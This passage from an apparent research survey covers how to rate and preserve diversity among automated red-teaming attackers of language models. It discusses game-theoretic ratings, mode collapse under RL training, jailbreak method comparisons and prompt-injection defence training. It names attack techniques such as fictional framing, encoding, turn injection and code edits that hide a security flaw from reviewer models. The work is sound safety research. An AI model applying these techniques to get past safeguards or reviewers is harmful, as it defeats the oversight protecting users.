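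Other ways of selecting a unique equilibrium can bring back the problem with clones. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) avoids the third player by treating the prompt as a given context and computing a separate equilibrium for each prompt. Two players each choose a model, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's model minus the share who prefer the other player's. This game is zero-sum and can still represent rock-paper-scissors cycles.

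To make the equilibrium unique, Ma and colleagues add a penalty that discourages putting too much weight on a few models. One common version uses the sum of the squared weights. If two models tie, each then gets a weight of 1/2. Adding a clone of one gives all three a weight of 1/3, so that model and its clone together get 2/3. A tester who wants one result for many prompts still has to decide how much each prompt counts.

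### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* avoids choosing an equilibrium by calculating ratings that do not depend on the choice. It uses *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which players can coordinate through a plan that recommends a strategy to each of them, possibly at random. Each player decides in advance whether to follow the plan. The plan is an equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring it and committing to a fixed strategy. An example is a traffic sign that tells everyone to drive on the left on odd days and on the right on even days.

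If σ(a) is the probability that the plan recommends a combination of strategies a, player i's *deviation gain* from committing to strategy s is

$$\delta_i(s)=\sum_a\sigma(a)\,\bigl[G_i(s,a_{-i})-G_i(a)\bigr]$$

G_i is the player's payoff, and a₋ᵢ is what the plan recommends to the others. The ratings come from a repeated linear program:

1. Find the plan that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
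2. Find the strategies whose gains prevent the maximum from going any lower. Record these gains as their ratings and fix them.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies, without changing the ratings already fixed, until every strategy has one.

Several plans may satisfy the final conditions, but they all give the same ratings. Each round fixes at least one rating, so there are never more rounds than strategies.

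For example, the road game could have a third option, driving in the middle, which always leads to a crash and a payoff of 0 for both drivers. In the first round, the best plan sends both drivers left half the time and right half the time. Following it always gives a payoff of 1, while committing to either side gives 1/2, so left and right both have a gain of −1/2. No plan can do better, because the gains for left and right always add up to at least −1. Committing to the middle gives 0, so the second round rates it −1.

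| Strategy | Average payoff | Average payoff with left cloned | Deviation rating, with or without the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (and its clone) | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Listing left twice makes it look better than right on average, but does not change the deviation ratings. These ratings also give a single result for a game with several equilibria.

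The paper proves that deviation ratings always exist and are unique for any number of players and any payoffs. They are never above 0. It also proves four other properties:

- If one strategy is at least as good as another whatever the other players do, its rating is at least as high.
- Adding a clone leaves the existing ratings unchanged, and the clone gets the same rating as the original.
- Adding a mixture of existing strategies also leaves their ratings unchanged. The mixture's rating is the weighted average of theirs.
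- Adding an amount to a player's payoffs that depends only on the other players' choices has no effect.

The last property means that subtracting the attacker's novelty bonus from the defender's payoff would not change any ratings, because the amount subtracted depends only on the attacker's choice. Adding the bonus to the attacker's payoff can change the ratings, because it alters what the attacker gains from each choice.

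Deviation ratings can improve on Nash averaging even in a zero-sum game. With a third target that no attacker breaks, the four-attacker example has many equilibria, and Nash averaging picks the one that weights all attackers equally. Against target 1, this mixture succeeds in 42.5% of tries if A's clone A′ is in the suite and 30% if it isn't. The deviation ratings of targets 1 and 2 are both −4/15 with or without A′, because the later rounds use the mixture of A and B with the highest worst-case success rate against those two targets. The two methods can therefore differ when there are several equilibria, although the paper calls Nash averaging a special case of deviation ratings, up to a constant.

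All four attackers tie at 0 in this example because the target player always picks the unbreakable target. *Deviation Ratings* criticizes adversarial choice of tasks for a similar reason and recommends the three-player form, in which a task player gains by separating the agents. An unbreakable target never separates two attackers, so the player choosing targets would gain nothing by picking it.

The paper applies this to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Four models tied for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was strong on a different task. For example, a coding task raised Claude's rating and a summarization task raised Gemini's. Elo ranked the models almost exactly by their average scores. For a red team, such a tie could be a reason to look for different strengths, but it does not prove that there are any.

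Another test used ratings to guide a search for strategies. Each player began with eight random strategies, and the lowest-rated quarter were replaced with new random ones in every round. Both average payoffs and deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium in a three-player version of poker, which is zero-sum, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game that is not zero-sum.

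Brandl's *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use coarse correlated equilibria. Among rules that always offer at least one plan and satisfy some consistency conditions, only this one lets players divide a strategy's probability among its clones in any way while still recommending a strategy that is always best. However, players decide whether to follow the plan before they hear its recommendation, so the plan may sometimes recommend a strategy that is worse than another whatever anyone else does. Brandl shows that ordinary correlated equilibria rule this out, but they limit how players can divide the probability among clones.

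α-Rank is another method that works for any number of players and does not require a zero-sum game. It imagines a process in which populations keep switching between strategies and rates each strategy by its long-run share, but it is not clone-invariant.

### What clone-invariant ratings leave out

A rating describes a single strategy, so it doesn't measure diversity, which is a property of a set. If three attackers each always break a different one of three targets, all three have a deviation rating of 0 in the game of attackers against targets. So do three copies of any one of these attackers. Counting the attackers with the top rating therefore gives three for both the diverse set and the set of copies.

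The maximum affinity entropy separates these two suites. With p = 1 and no similarities except between exact copies, it equals 1 − 1/C for C distinct strategies, which is 2/3 for the three specialists and 0 for the copies. But it doesn't account for how strong the strategies are, so adding an attacker that never succeeds to the specialists would raise it from 2/3 to 3/4.

Near-copies are more difficult than exact ones because somebody has to decide how similar they are. Liu and colleagues use the average squared difference D between two strategies' payoffs and convert it to a similarity:

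$$K=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{(2\sigma)^2}\right)$$

The width σ determines which strategies count as nearly the same. In the example with A and two copies of B, if the copies have a similarity of only 0.5, the distribution with the greatest affinity entropy gives them a combined 53% of the weight, compared with 50% if they were identical and 67% if they were unrelated.

The researchers also tested near-copies by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of the copied prompts. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 near-copies. But at the width they report (σ² = 10⁻⁶), noise of this size reduces the similarity between a copy and its original to about 0.0002. Affinity entropy would treat the two as almost unrelated, so the stability probably had another cause.

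Voting theory has the same problem. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies three voting rules that ignore exact clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. With four or more candidates, none of the rules is guaranteed to ignore near-clones, however close they are to being exact clones. In real votes, including Scottish local elections and figure skating, removing one of two candidates was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being clones.

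Delemazure also shows that two sensible measures of closeness can disagree. One is the share of voters who do not rank two candidates next to each other, and the other is the average number of candidates ranked between them. In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, nine voters rank the first pair next to each other, but the tenth puts 98 candidates between them. Six voters rank the second pair next to each other, and the other four put one candidate between them. The first pair is closer by the share of voters (0.1 against 0.4) but much farther apart by the average (9.8 against 0.4). If the voters were targets and the candidates attackers, a tester would have to decide whether one large difference matters more than several small ones. It often would for a red team, because the exception may be a target that only one of the two attackers can break.

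Near-clones can also make evaluation less accurate when testers choose which comparisons to run as they go. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added near-clones to simulated groups of agents and found that ranking errors generally increased. Each clone ranked next to its original on every task, so this was a fairly mild test.

No rating method can account for an attacker that is missing from the table. *Deviation Ratings* illustrates this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same strategy. When the population includes all three strategies, their deviation ratings tie, even if most of the other strategies are close to paper. Without strategies that play mostly scissors, paper gets the highest rating. Similarly, if a suite lacks the only attacker that can break a target, the target will look safe even if every rating in the table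 is correct.

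## What happens to diversity when attackers are trained

Training an attacker to succeed more often can make it stop using techniques that still work. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. For example, when Beutel and colleagues rewarded an attacker only for success, its attacks became far less diverse than those of an untrained attacker. Researchers have since tried training attackers against defenders that also learn, against many defenders at once, and alongside other attackers. Some report that these methods preserve diversity and others report that they don't, partly because they measure different things.

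### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker uses fictional framing in half of its attempts and encoded text in the other half. Fictional framing succeeds 30% of the time and encoding 20%. In a simple model of training, the attacker uses each technique in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes. Fictional framing then makes up 60% of attempts after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. By then the ASR has risen only from 25% to almost 30%, but the attacker has nearly stopped using encoding, which may exploit a different weakness.

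*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, creates a similar pressure. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attack i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

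If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula does not favor variety. Suppose 6 of 16 attacks succeed, five with fictional framing and one with encoding. Each success gets the same advantage, so fictional framing gets five times as much total reinforcement as encoding. If all 16 attacks succeed with one technique, every advantage is 0 and the reward does not push the attacker toward other techniques.

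Rare successes also have a large influence. When only one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets nearly four times the advantage that each success gets when eight succeed. A few lucky attacks early in training can therefore strongly affect what the attacker tries next.

### A game between two populations

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, attribute mode collapse to training against a target that never changes. In their example of an attacker trained this way, the attacks were concentrated on two topics, with 54.7% about stealing and 23.1% about killing. These figures don't measure how varied the attacker's techniques were.

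Their solution is a game played over several rounds of conversation, with a population of models on each side. The method repeatedly solves this game, looking for mixtures of models that the other side cannot easily exploit, and includes a measure of diversity among the attacks. Ma and colleagues report more varied attacks, but the method combines populations, learning opponents, longer conversations and the diversity measure, so the overall result does not show which of these matters most.

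They also claim that the red-team game is shaped like a *spinning top*, where height represents skill and width represents the extent of rock-paper-scissors cycles. The weakest players lose to almost everyone and the strongest beat almost everyone, so most cycles occur among players of middling skill. A single learner can get stuck in these cycles, while a varied population can find strategies that beat every strategy in them.

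Ma and colleagues go too far in saying that this shape confirms the need for a diverse population. Their results describe only the models they tested, and another set of attackers and defenders could have a different shape. The spinning top also implies that cycles become rarer at high skill, so populations might help less once attackers are strong. A red team could still want variety then, because it aims to find different failures as well as to win.

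Noise can also look like cycles. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders together, then tested saved versions of each against one another, with 120 attempts per pairing. They considered counting the pairs of versions in which each did better than the other against at least one opponent. But when they shuffled the results to remove real structure, an average of 14 out of 15 pairs still met this condition, so they did not use the count as evidence of cycles. Most of the pattern in their table came from differences in overall skill, although some versions seemed to do unusually well against particular opponents.

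### Training against a defender that learns

A defender that learns might keep an attacker diverse by blocking whichever technique the attacker relies on. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tests this idea with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and the model learns from the result in both roles.

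Measured by embedding similarity, this attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The study also mapped the embeddings of attacks based on 1,000 different requests. Attacks from the attacker with the fixed defender were scattered at first but later gathered into a few clusters, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests were about other subjects.

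The reward may have made this easier because it checks that a harmful request stays harmful after rewriting, but not that its subject stays the same. An attacker could therefore rewrite many requests to be about the same topic without a penalty. Embeddings depend strongly on topic, so the 17.8% may partly reflect a wider range of topics. That figure also compares two trained attackers, so it does not show how much of the original model's diversity either one kept.

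In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had less success with a defender that also learns. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. It produced strong attackers, but their attacks still collapsed onto a narrow set of framings.

They then tried to restore diversity by making the attacker's choice of words more random. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each, changing only how they controlled *entropy*, which here measures the randomness of each next word. One attacker had no control, one earned a bonus for high entropy, and a third used a method called OPEFO that balances the changes in entropy during training. Each wrote eight attacks per goal against GPT-4.1, with these results:

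| Entropy control | ASR | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered the ASR by about ten percentage points, and a larger bonus made the text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attackers without the bonus almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also used documentaries, training courses and similar settings, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional context, so an attacker can choose its words more randomly without changing its technique.

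These three attackers trained against a fixed model, so the table does not measure collapse under co-training, which the study describes only in words. The set-up may also have reduced diversity, because part of the attacker's reward was for following the strategy in its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that varying those instructions might help, but did not test this.

### Many defenders at once

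Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse and did worse against models they had not trained on. Attackers trained against only one often narrowed too, as in the early GPT-Red runs described above. Training against many defenders reduced the problem.

The four-attacker example from the introduction shows why this could work. Suppose an attacker faces targets 1 and 2 equally often and can learn both A's and B's techniques. If it cannot tell the targets apart, its best choice is to always use A's technique, for an average ASR of 40%. If it can tell them apart, it can use A's technique on target 1 and B's on target 2, for an average of 60%. Having two targets therefore helps preserve both techniques only if the attacker can adapt to each one. GPT-Red can query a defender repeatedly before submitting an attack, so it has a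 way to adapt.

Even so, an attacker could use a different technique for each defender but only one against each. The earlier experiment with nine fixed defenders is evidence of variety across defenders. For variety against a single defender, Wallace and colleagues rely on "qualitative inspection", meaning they read the attacks. They report strong diversity even within a single training environment, but give no score for that diversity.

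An attacker can also change techniques over time without being diverse at any one moment. Wallace and colleagues saw that during self-play the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacks from a whole run could form a varied suite even if each saved version of the attacker relied on one technique. Testers who used only the final version would lose that variety, so saving attacks throughout training may be worthwhile.

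### Attack diversity retention

Tava turns the within-goal distances described earlier into a measure called *attack diversity retention* (ADR), which compares the attacker's spread after u updates with its spread before training:

$$ADR(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between valid attacks written for goal b. An ADR of 1 means the average spread within a goal has not changed, and 0.75 means it has fallen by a quarter. In one run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

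Tava's first study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with GRPO against a smaller Phi-4 defender. Each of three runs had 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates followed by one defender update. The attacker was rewarded only for success. The runs ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Against the untrained defender, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

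The decline was not steady. In two runs, ADR first rose, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that training made the attacker more diverse. Tava chose to end training after seeing ADRs clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Choosing the stopping point this way can make the final result look more certain than it is.

Longer attacks explain part of the fall. Average length grew by 16% in one run and roughly doubled in the other two, and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ADRs to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

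ADR is also a poor measure of the mix of techniques. In the first run, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successful training attacks at the last update. In the third, it accounted for 32%, and three other techniques accounted for 30%, 19% and 17%. The Simpson index, the chance that two random successes use different techniques, was about 0.36 in the first run and 0.74 in the third, yet both runs had a final ADR of 0.63. The technique labels are approximate because they come from embeddings and give each attack only one technique, but the difference is large.

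Another limitation is that ADR includes failed attacks. The untrained attacker's first attempt succeeded on at most one of 26 goals, so the starting spread mostly describes attacks that did not work. Losing some of this variety may be harmless, but successful attacks also appear to have become more alike. Combining Tava's figures for all training attacks with those for successful ones suggests that the spread among successes fell by about 24% to 31%. This estimate is rough because many goals had too few successes at the start to be included.

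### Freezing the defender

The first study could not show whether the defender's learning caused the narrowing, because the defender learned in every run. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) therefore compared three new runs: one repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one used co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved. ASR here is the share of attempts that succeed against the untrained defender, and each iteration includes one attacker update.

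| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| ASR at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| ASR at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

At iteration 12, the co-trained attacker seems to have kept most of its diversity, while the attacker trained against a frozen defender has lost half. By iteration 24, the two attackers are almost equally diverse. In these runs, training the defender alongside the attacker delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

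The comparison at iteration 12 also overstates the benefit of the lower learning rate, because that attacker had kept nearly all its diversity but had learned much less. When Tava compared the runs at similar ASRs of 40% to 50%, the average ADR was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 with the lower learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, so the exact values are uncertain, but the results show that comparing attackers only after equal amounts of training can favor the one that has learned least.

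### What could cause the narrowing

Tava examined six possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to block some attacks | Freeze the defender | The attacker narrowed sooner |
| Some attacks work better than others | Compare attacks that resemble earlier successes with the rest | Their ASR was 10 to 15 points higher, even with a frozen defender |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Compare the spread of successes with that of all valid attacks | Successes were closer together at all 72 updates in the three earlier runs |
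| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | Compare the chosen attacks with all valid ones | Their diversity was almost identical |
| A few updates are very large | Halve the learning rate | ADR still fell by 0.295 |
| ADR reflects length, not variety | Adjust for length | ADR rose by 0.05 to 0.14 but stayed below 1 |

The second and third explanations fit together. If certain attacks work slightly better, rewarding success can lead the attacker to produce more attacks like them. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% by iterations 21 to 24.

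Attacks with the most common opening succeeded only 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others. Late in the co-trained run, attacks with that opening worked in 62% of attempts and the others in 52%. The attacker had therefore almost stopped using alternatives that worked more than half the time, much as in the simple model of two techniques.

However, Tava did not change the reward or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a technique that is overrepresented among successes should usually gain share in the next iteration. The correlation between overrepresentation and gain in share was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the three new ones (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). Errors by the judge could also explain why some attacks had an advantage,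 since one classifier made all the decisions about success.

The choice of measure also affects whether any narrowing is visible. Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same goal and found that their average Jaccard distance stayed within 4% of its starting value in every run. These attacks shared few sequences even at the start, so the distance was already near its maximum of 1. A tester using only this measure would have missed both the shared opening and the large fall in embedding distance.

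### How much one run can show

Each of the three set-ups in Tava's second study was run only once. All three runs used the same random seed, but this did not make their training identical. The co-trained and frozen set-ups were the same until the first defender update, which came after iteration 2. Yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, so chance alone can produce a sizeable gap.

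The three earlier runs used the same co-training method, and their ADRs at iteration 12 were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The new co-trained run's 0.891 was therefore unusually high, and the average of all four was 0.763. The frozen run's 0.496 is still well below all four, but it is 0.27 below their average, compared with 0.40 below the new co-trained run. Nobody knows how much the ADR would differ in another run with a frozen defender.

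The frozen run also began with two very large updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. The defender updates in the other runs were small, at about 12 optimization steps each. A defender that learns faster might delay the narrowing longer or prevent it.

Tava calculated the published intervals by resampling the 26 goals within each run, so they measure how much the result depends on the choice of goals, but not how much it would change if someone trained the attacker again. Several more runs of each set-up would be the most useful next test.

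### Keeping several attackers different

Pahwa and colleagues try to keep a group of attackers diverse. They train four attackers and four defenders, each a small modification of the same base model. An attacker edits software to complete a normal programming task while hiding a security weakness in the change, and a defender reviews the result. The attacker earns a reward only if the software still works, a test exploit succeeds, and the defenders do not fully identify the problem.

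The reward compares attackers that faced the same task and the same defenders, so an attacker doesn't gain just from getting an easier task. The reward includes no bonus for being different, but every 50 rounds the system removes the attacker with the lowest fitness, which combines an attacker's results with its difference from the most similar other attacker. This difference is measured by six features of how the attacker hides the weakness, such as whether the edit is in one place or several. The system then adds a modified version of a surviving attacker or a combination of two.

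Without this process, the four attackers became more alike. Their strategies covered an average of 3.2 of the six features, down from 5.4 with the full method, and 5 in 12 runs collapsed, up from 1 in 12. Using a population of attackers therefore does not guarantee diversity, because they can all learn the same strategy.

The evidence for the full method is promising but limited. The method selects attackers partly for differences on the same six features that the coverage score uses, so its higher coverage partly reflects that selection. The count of collapsed runs depends less directly on those features, but it is small. If both versions had the same true collapse rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The comparison also removed both the replacement of weak attackers and the diversity term at once, so it does not show which one mattered.

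Some of the variety also comes from the instructions, because each task tells the attacker which combination of the six features to aim for. This is a sensible way to get a broad range of attacks, but the result does not show how diverse the attackers would be if they chose their own strategies.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their defenders, their measures and what they compare the trained attacker with:

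| System or study | Defenders in training | Measure of diversity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, sharing the attacker's model | Embedding similarity | Attacker trained against a fixed defender | 17.8% more diverse |
| AdvGRPO | One | Reading the attacks | No numerical baseline | Collapse onto a few framings |
| GPT-Red | Many | Reading the attacks | Earlier runs with one defender | Less collapse |
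| Tava, three runs | One | ADR | Untrained attacker | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Tava, frozen defender | One | ADR | Untrained attacker | 0.519 at iteration 24 |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four | Six features of concealment | Same method without replacement or a diversity term | 5.4 features covered instead of 3.2 |

The choice of baseline explains much of the apparent conflict between Self-RedTeam and Tava. Self-RedTeam's attacker was more diverse than one trained against a fixed defender. Tava's co-trained attacker was too, by 80% at iteration 12 and by 6% at iteration 24, but it had lost almost half of its original diversity by the end. Training against a learning defender can preserve more diversity than training against a fixed one and still allow a large decline. Self-RedTeam might show the same decline if its attacker were compared with the untrained model.

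The raw distances are even harder to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a mean embedding distance of 0.30 for an attacker that almost always used the same kind of story, while Tava's attackers scored only 0.21 to 0.24 before training. Both studies used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and eight attacks per goal, but differences in the encoder or the attacker's instructions could explain why the collapsed attacker scored higher than the untrained ones. ADR avoids part of the problem by comparing each attacker with its own starting point, but ADRs from different encoders may not be comparable either.

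The number of defenders also affects what "diverse" means. GPT-Red's training encourages an attacker to use different attacks on different defenders. ADR measures how much attacks vary when the goal and attacker are fixed, and Pahwa and colleagues measure differences in strategy within a population. An attacker could adapt well to nine defenders and still have a low ADR if it writes nearly the same attack each time it faces a given defender. GPT-Red's results therefore do not contradict Tava's, and a low ADR would not by itself show that GPT-Red had failed.

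Adding defenders or slowing the updates does not change the attacker's incentive to repeat whatever works best. Both Tava and Bullwinkel et al. suggest rewarding differences between attacks, as earlier researchers did with text-based novelty rewards. For AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel et al. recommend defining novelty by strategy rather than by individual words. Tava proposes testing whether such a reward can raise ADR without changing ASR. That test should also count techniques, because an attacker could raise ADR by varying how it tells the same kind of story.

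## Whether measured diversity predicts better testing

Testers want varied attacks because a varied suite should find more real failures for the same effort, and because a model trained against it should better resist attacks it was not trained on. A diversity score is useful if it predicts at least one of these outcomes. Few studies have checked whether diversity scores do so, and fewer still have varied an attacker's diversity while keeping everything else the same.

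### Diversity and attack success in OpenRT

The *OpenRT* study of January 2026 ran dozens of attack methods against 20 models. It scored each method's diversity on one model, GPT-5.2, as the mean cosine distance between the method's successful prompts. ASR here is the share of harmful requests on which a method succeeded. The last column gives each method's lowest ASR across the study's ten multimodal models, which include GPT-5.2.

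| Method | Diversity on GPT-5.2 | ASR on GPT-5.2 | Lowest ASR on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% | 74.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% | 47.5% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% | 13.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| JOOD | below 0.001 | 65.0% | 38.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

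Rainbow Teaming's score is the most surprising, because its designers built it to fill a grid with different kinds of attack. *OpenRT* concludes that Rainbow Teaming writes nearly identical prompts for different requests, but the method's ASR on GPT-5.2 was only 0.5%. The study's success rates come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming probably succeeded once. The formula measures distances between prompts, so it gives no score for a single prompt. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of requests, which would have been enough to measure its diversity properly.

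Another entry suggests that the scores do not all follow the stated definition. The HADES method has a diversity score of 0.604 on GPT-5.2, although it never succeeded there. If the researchers included failed prompts, Rainbow Teaming's low score could be correct, but it would mostly describe failed attacks. Either way, the score does not contradict the earlier finding that Rainbow Teaming could fill most of its grid, because that finding came from other targets and counted categories instead of measuring distances.

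JOOD works by altering images, so an embedding of the accompanying text would miss any variety in the pictures. Its diversity score was near zero, but it succeeded on at least 38% of requests against each of the ten models. Only EvoSynth and X-Teaming had a higher minimum success rate. Mousetrap also had a low diversity score and a high attack success rate on GPT-5.2, but it never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester could not have told from the text scores which of the two would work on more models.

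Overall, the more diverse methods tended to succeed more often, but only slightly. Across the 14 methods that had at least two successes and whose scores the study discusses, the rank correlation between diversity and ASR is about 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in eight.

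Even a strong correlation would not show that diversity caused the attacks to succeed. Many of the high-scoring methods use a language model to rewrite prompts based on the target's replies, which could make the attacks both more varied in wording and more effective. The methods also differed in token use, with GPTFuzzer using 9.4 million tokens against GPT-5.2 and several simpler methods using fewer than 200,000. The study recommends diverse methods for discovering weaknesses and narrow ones for exploiting known weaknesses. This recommendation is plausible, but the study did not count distinct weaknesses, so it does not test the advice.

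### Broad searches and single techniques

A search over many techniques can leave a serious weakness within one of them largely unexplored. The best example is the Gemini 3.8 Flash result in the introduction, which Damianakis and Psounis take from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but withstood an attacker limited to "turn injection" in only 36%.

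The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the restricted one broke 64%, so at least 24% of all scenarios were broken by the restricted attacker but not the general one. The true figure could be higher, because some scenarios may have been broken only by the general attacker.

This is closer to a controlled comparison than OpenRT's, because the target and scenarios were the same. However, the wording only implies that both attackers had 150 attempts, and one technique may have been unusually effective against this model. Google's newer model, Argon, may also be less vulnerable. According to Google's report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, it "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests" of prompt injection.

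The result shows a weakness of coverage as a measure. If the general attacker had succeeded once with turn injection, coverage would have counted the technique as found, even though many more scenarios were vulnerable to it. A tester could instead give each technique a full budget and report its ASR separately. With 34 techniques and 150 attempts per technique, this takes 5,100 attempts per scenario instead of 150, so it may be practical only for the most promising techniques.

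Covering more techniques does not necessarily break many more scenarios. In the AUTOPI experiments, rewriting one fixed attack broke 68.2% of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios. Adding the successes of the broad sweep raised this to 70.6%, an increase of about 23 scenarios. Running both took about 2.3 times as much computing as rewriting alone.

The sweep was more useful on IPI Arena, where the fixed attack in its original form broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts each, the sweep broke 14 scenarios and rewriting broke 12. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that breadth matters more when the tester has no strong attack to start from.

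Counting broken scenarios may also undervalue the sweep, because a scenario that fails in two ways counts only once. If a developer repaired the weakness behind the fixed attack, some of the sweep's other techniques might still work in the same scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on their attacks, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

### Training a defender on narrow attacks

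Several studies have tested whether varied attacks produce better defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ASPIRE, trained a small Qwen model to resist prompt injection. The training set combined fixed templates with attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that had concentrated on two templates. After training, an unseen family of attacks succeeded in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%.

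The researchers conclude that adversarial training needs a range of strategies. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it compares one model before and after training, with no second model trained on an equal number of varied attacks. The rise is also only about 21 cases out of 420, from a single training run.

The same model's average ASR did fall, from 33.3% to 19.6%, over five attack families that the researchers treat as unseen. However, two of the five are the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. The training also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. Narrow training therefore seems to have helped against some attacks but made the model considerably less useful, and it may have made one kind of attack more effective.

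### Rewarding new strategies

He, Wang and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies. Their measure of novelty needs no fixed taxonomy and works as follows:

1. A language model names and explains the strategy behind each attack.
2. An algorithm called *dictionary learning* finds a set of basic strategies that can be combined to approximate the embeddings of these explanations.
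3. For a new attack, the algorithm picks the basic strategies that best reconstruct its explanation. A judge model then gives a score s from 1 to 5 for how fully they account for the attack.
4. The attacker receives a diversity reward of

$$r=1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

An attack with a score of 2 earns 0.75, and an attack that the dictionary fully explains earns 0. Every 50 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary to include successful attacks that scored 1 or 2, so repeating a new strategy earns less once it is in the dictionary. The measure should be less sensitive to wording than text distances are, but it depends on one model to describe the strategies and on a judge to compare them.

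To test the reward, the researchers trained one attacker with it and one without. They divided each run into 50-step phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested the defenders on ChatInject, an attack family kept out of training. They also used a separate, fixed dictionary to measure how well known strategies explained the attacks. A lower score means the attacks were more novel.

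| Attacker | Explained by known strategies, first phase | Explained by known strategies, last phase | Defender's ASR, first phase | Defender's ASR, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The reward made the attacks more novel, and in the last phase the defender trained on them had a slightly lower ASR than the other defender, 20% compared with 25%. This difference may be chance. In the first phase, the two attackers' novelty scores were almost equal, yet the defender trained on the rewarded attacks had an ASR of 50% and the other had 20%. Something other than measured novelty caused that gap, which was six times as large as the final one. With only one run of each kind, the fall from 50% to 20% could partly be a recovery from a bad start.

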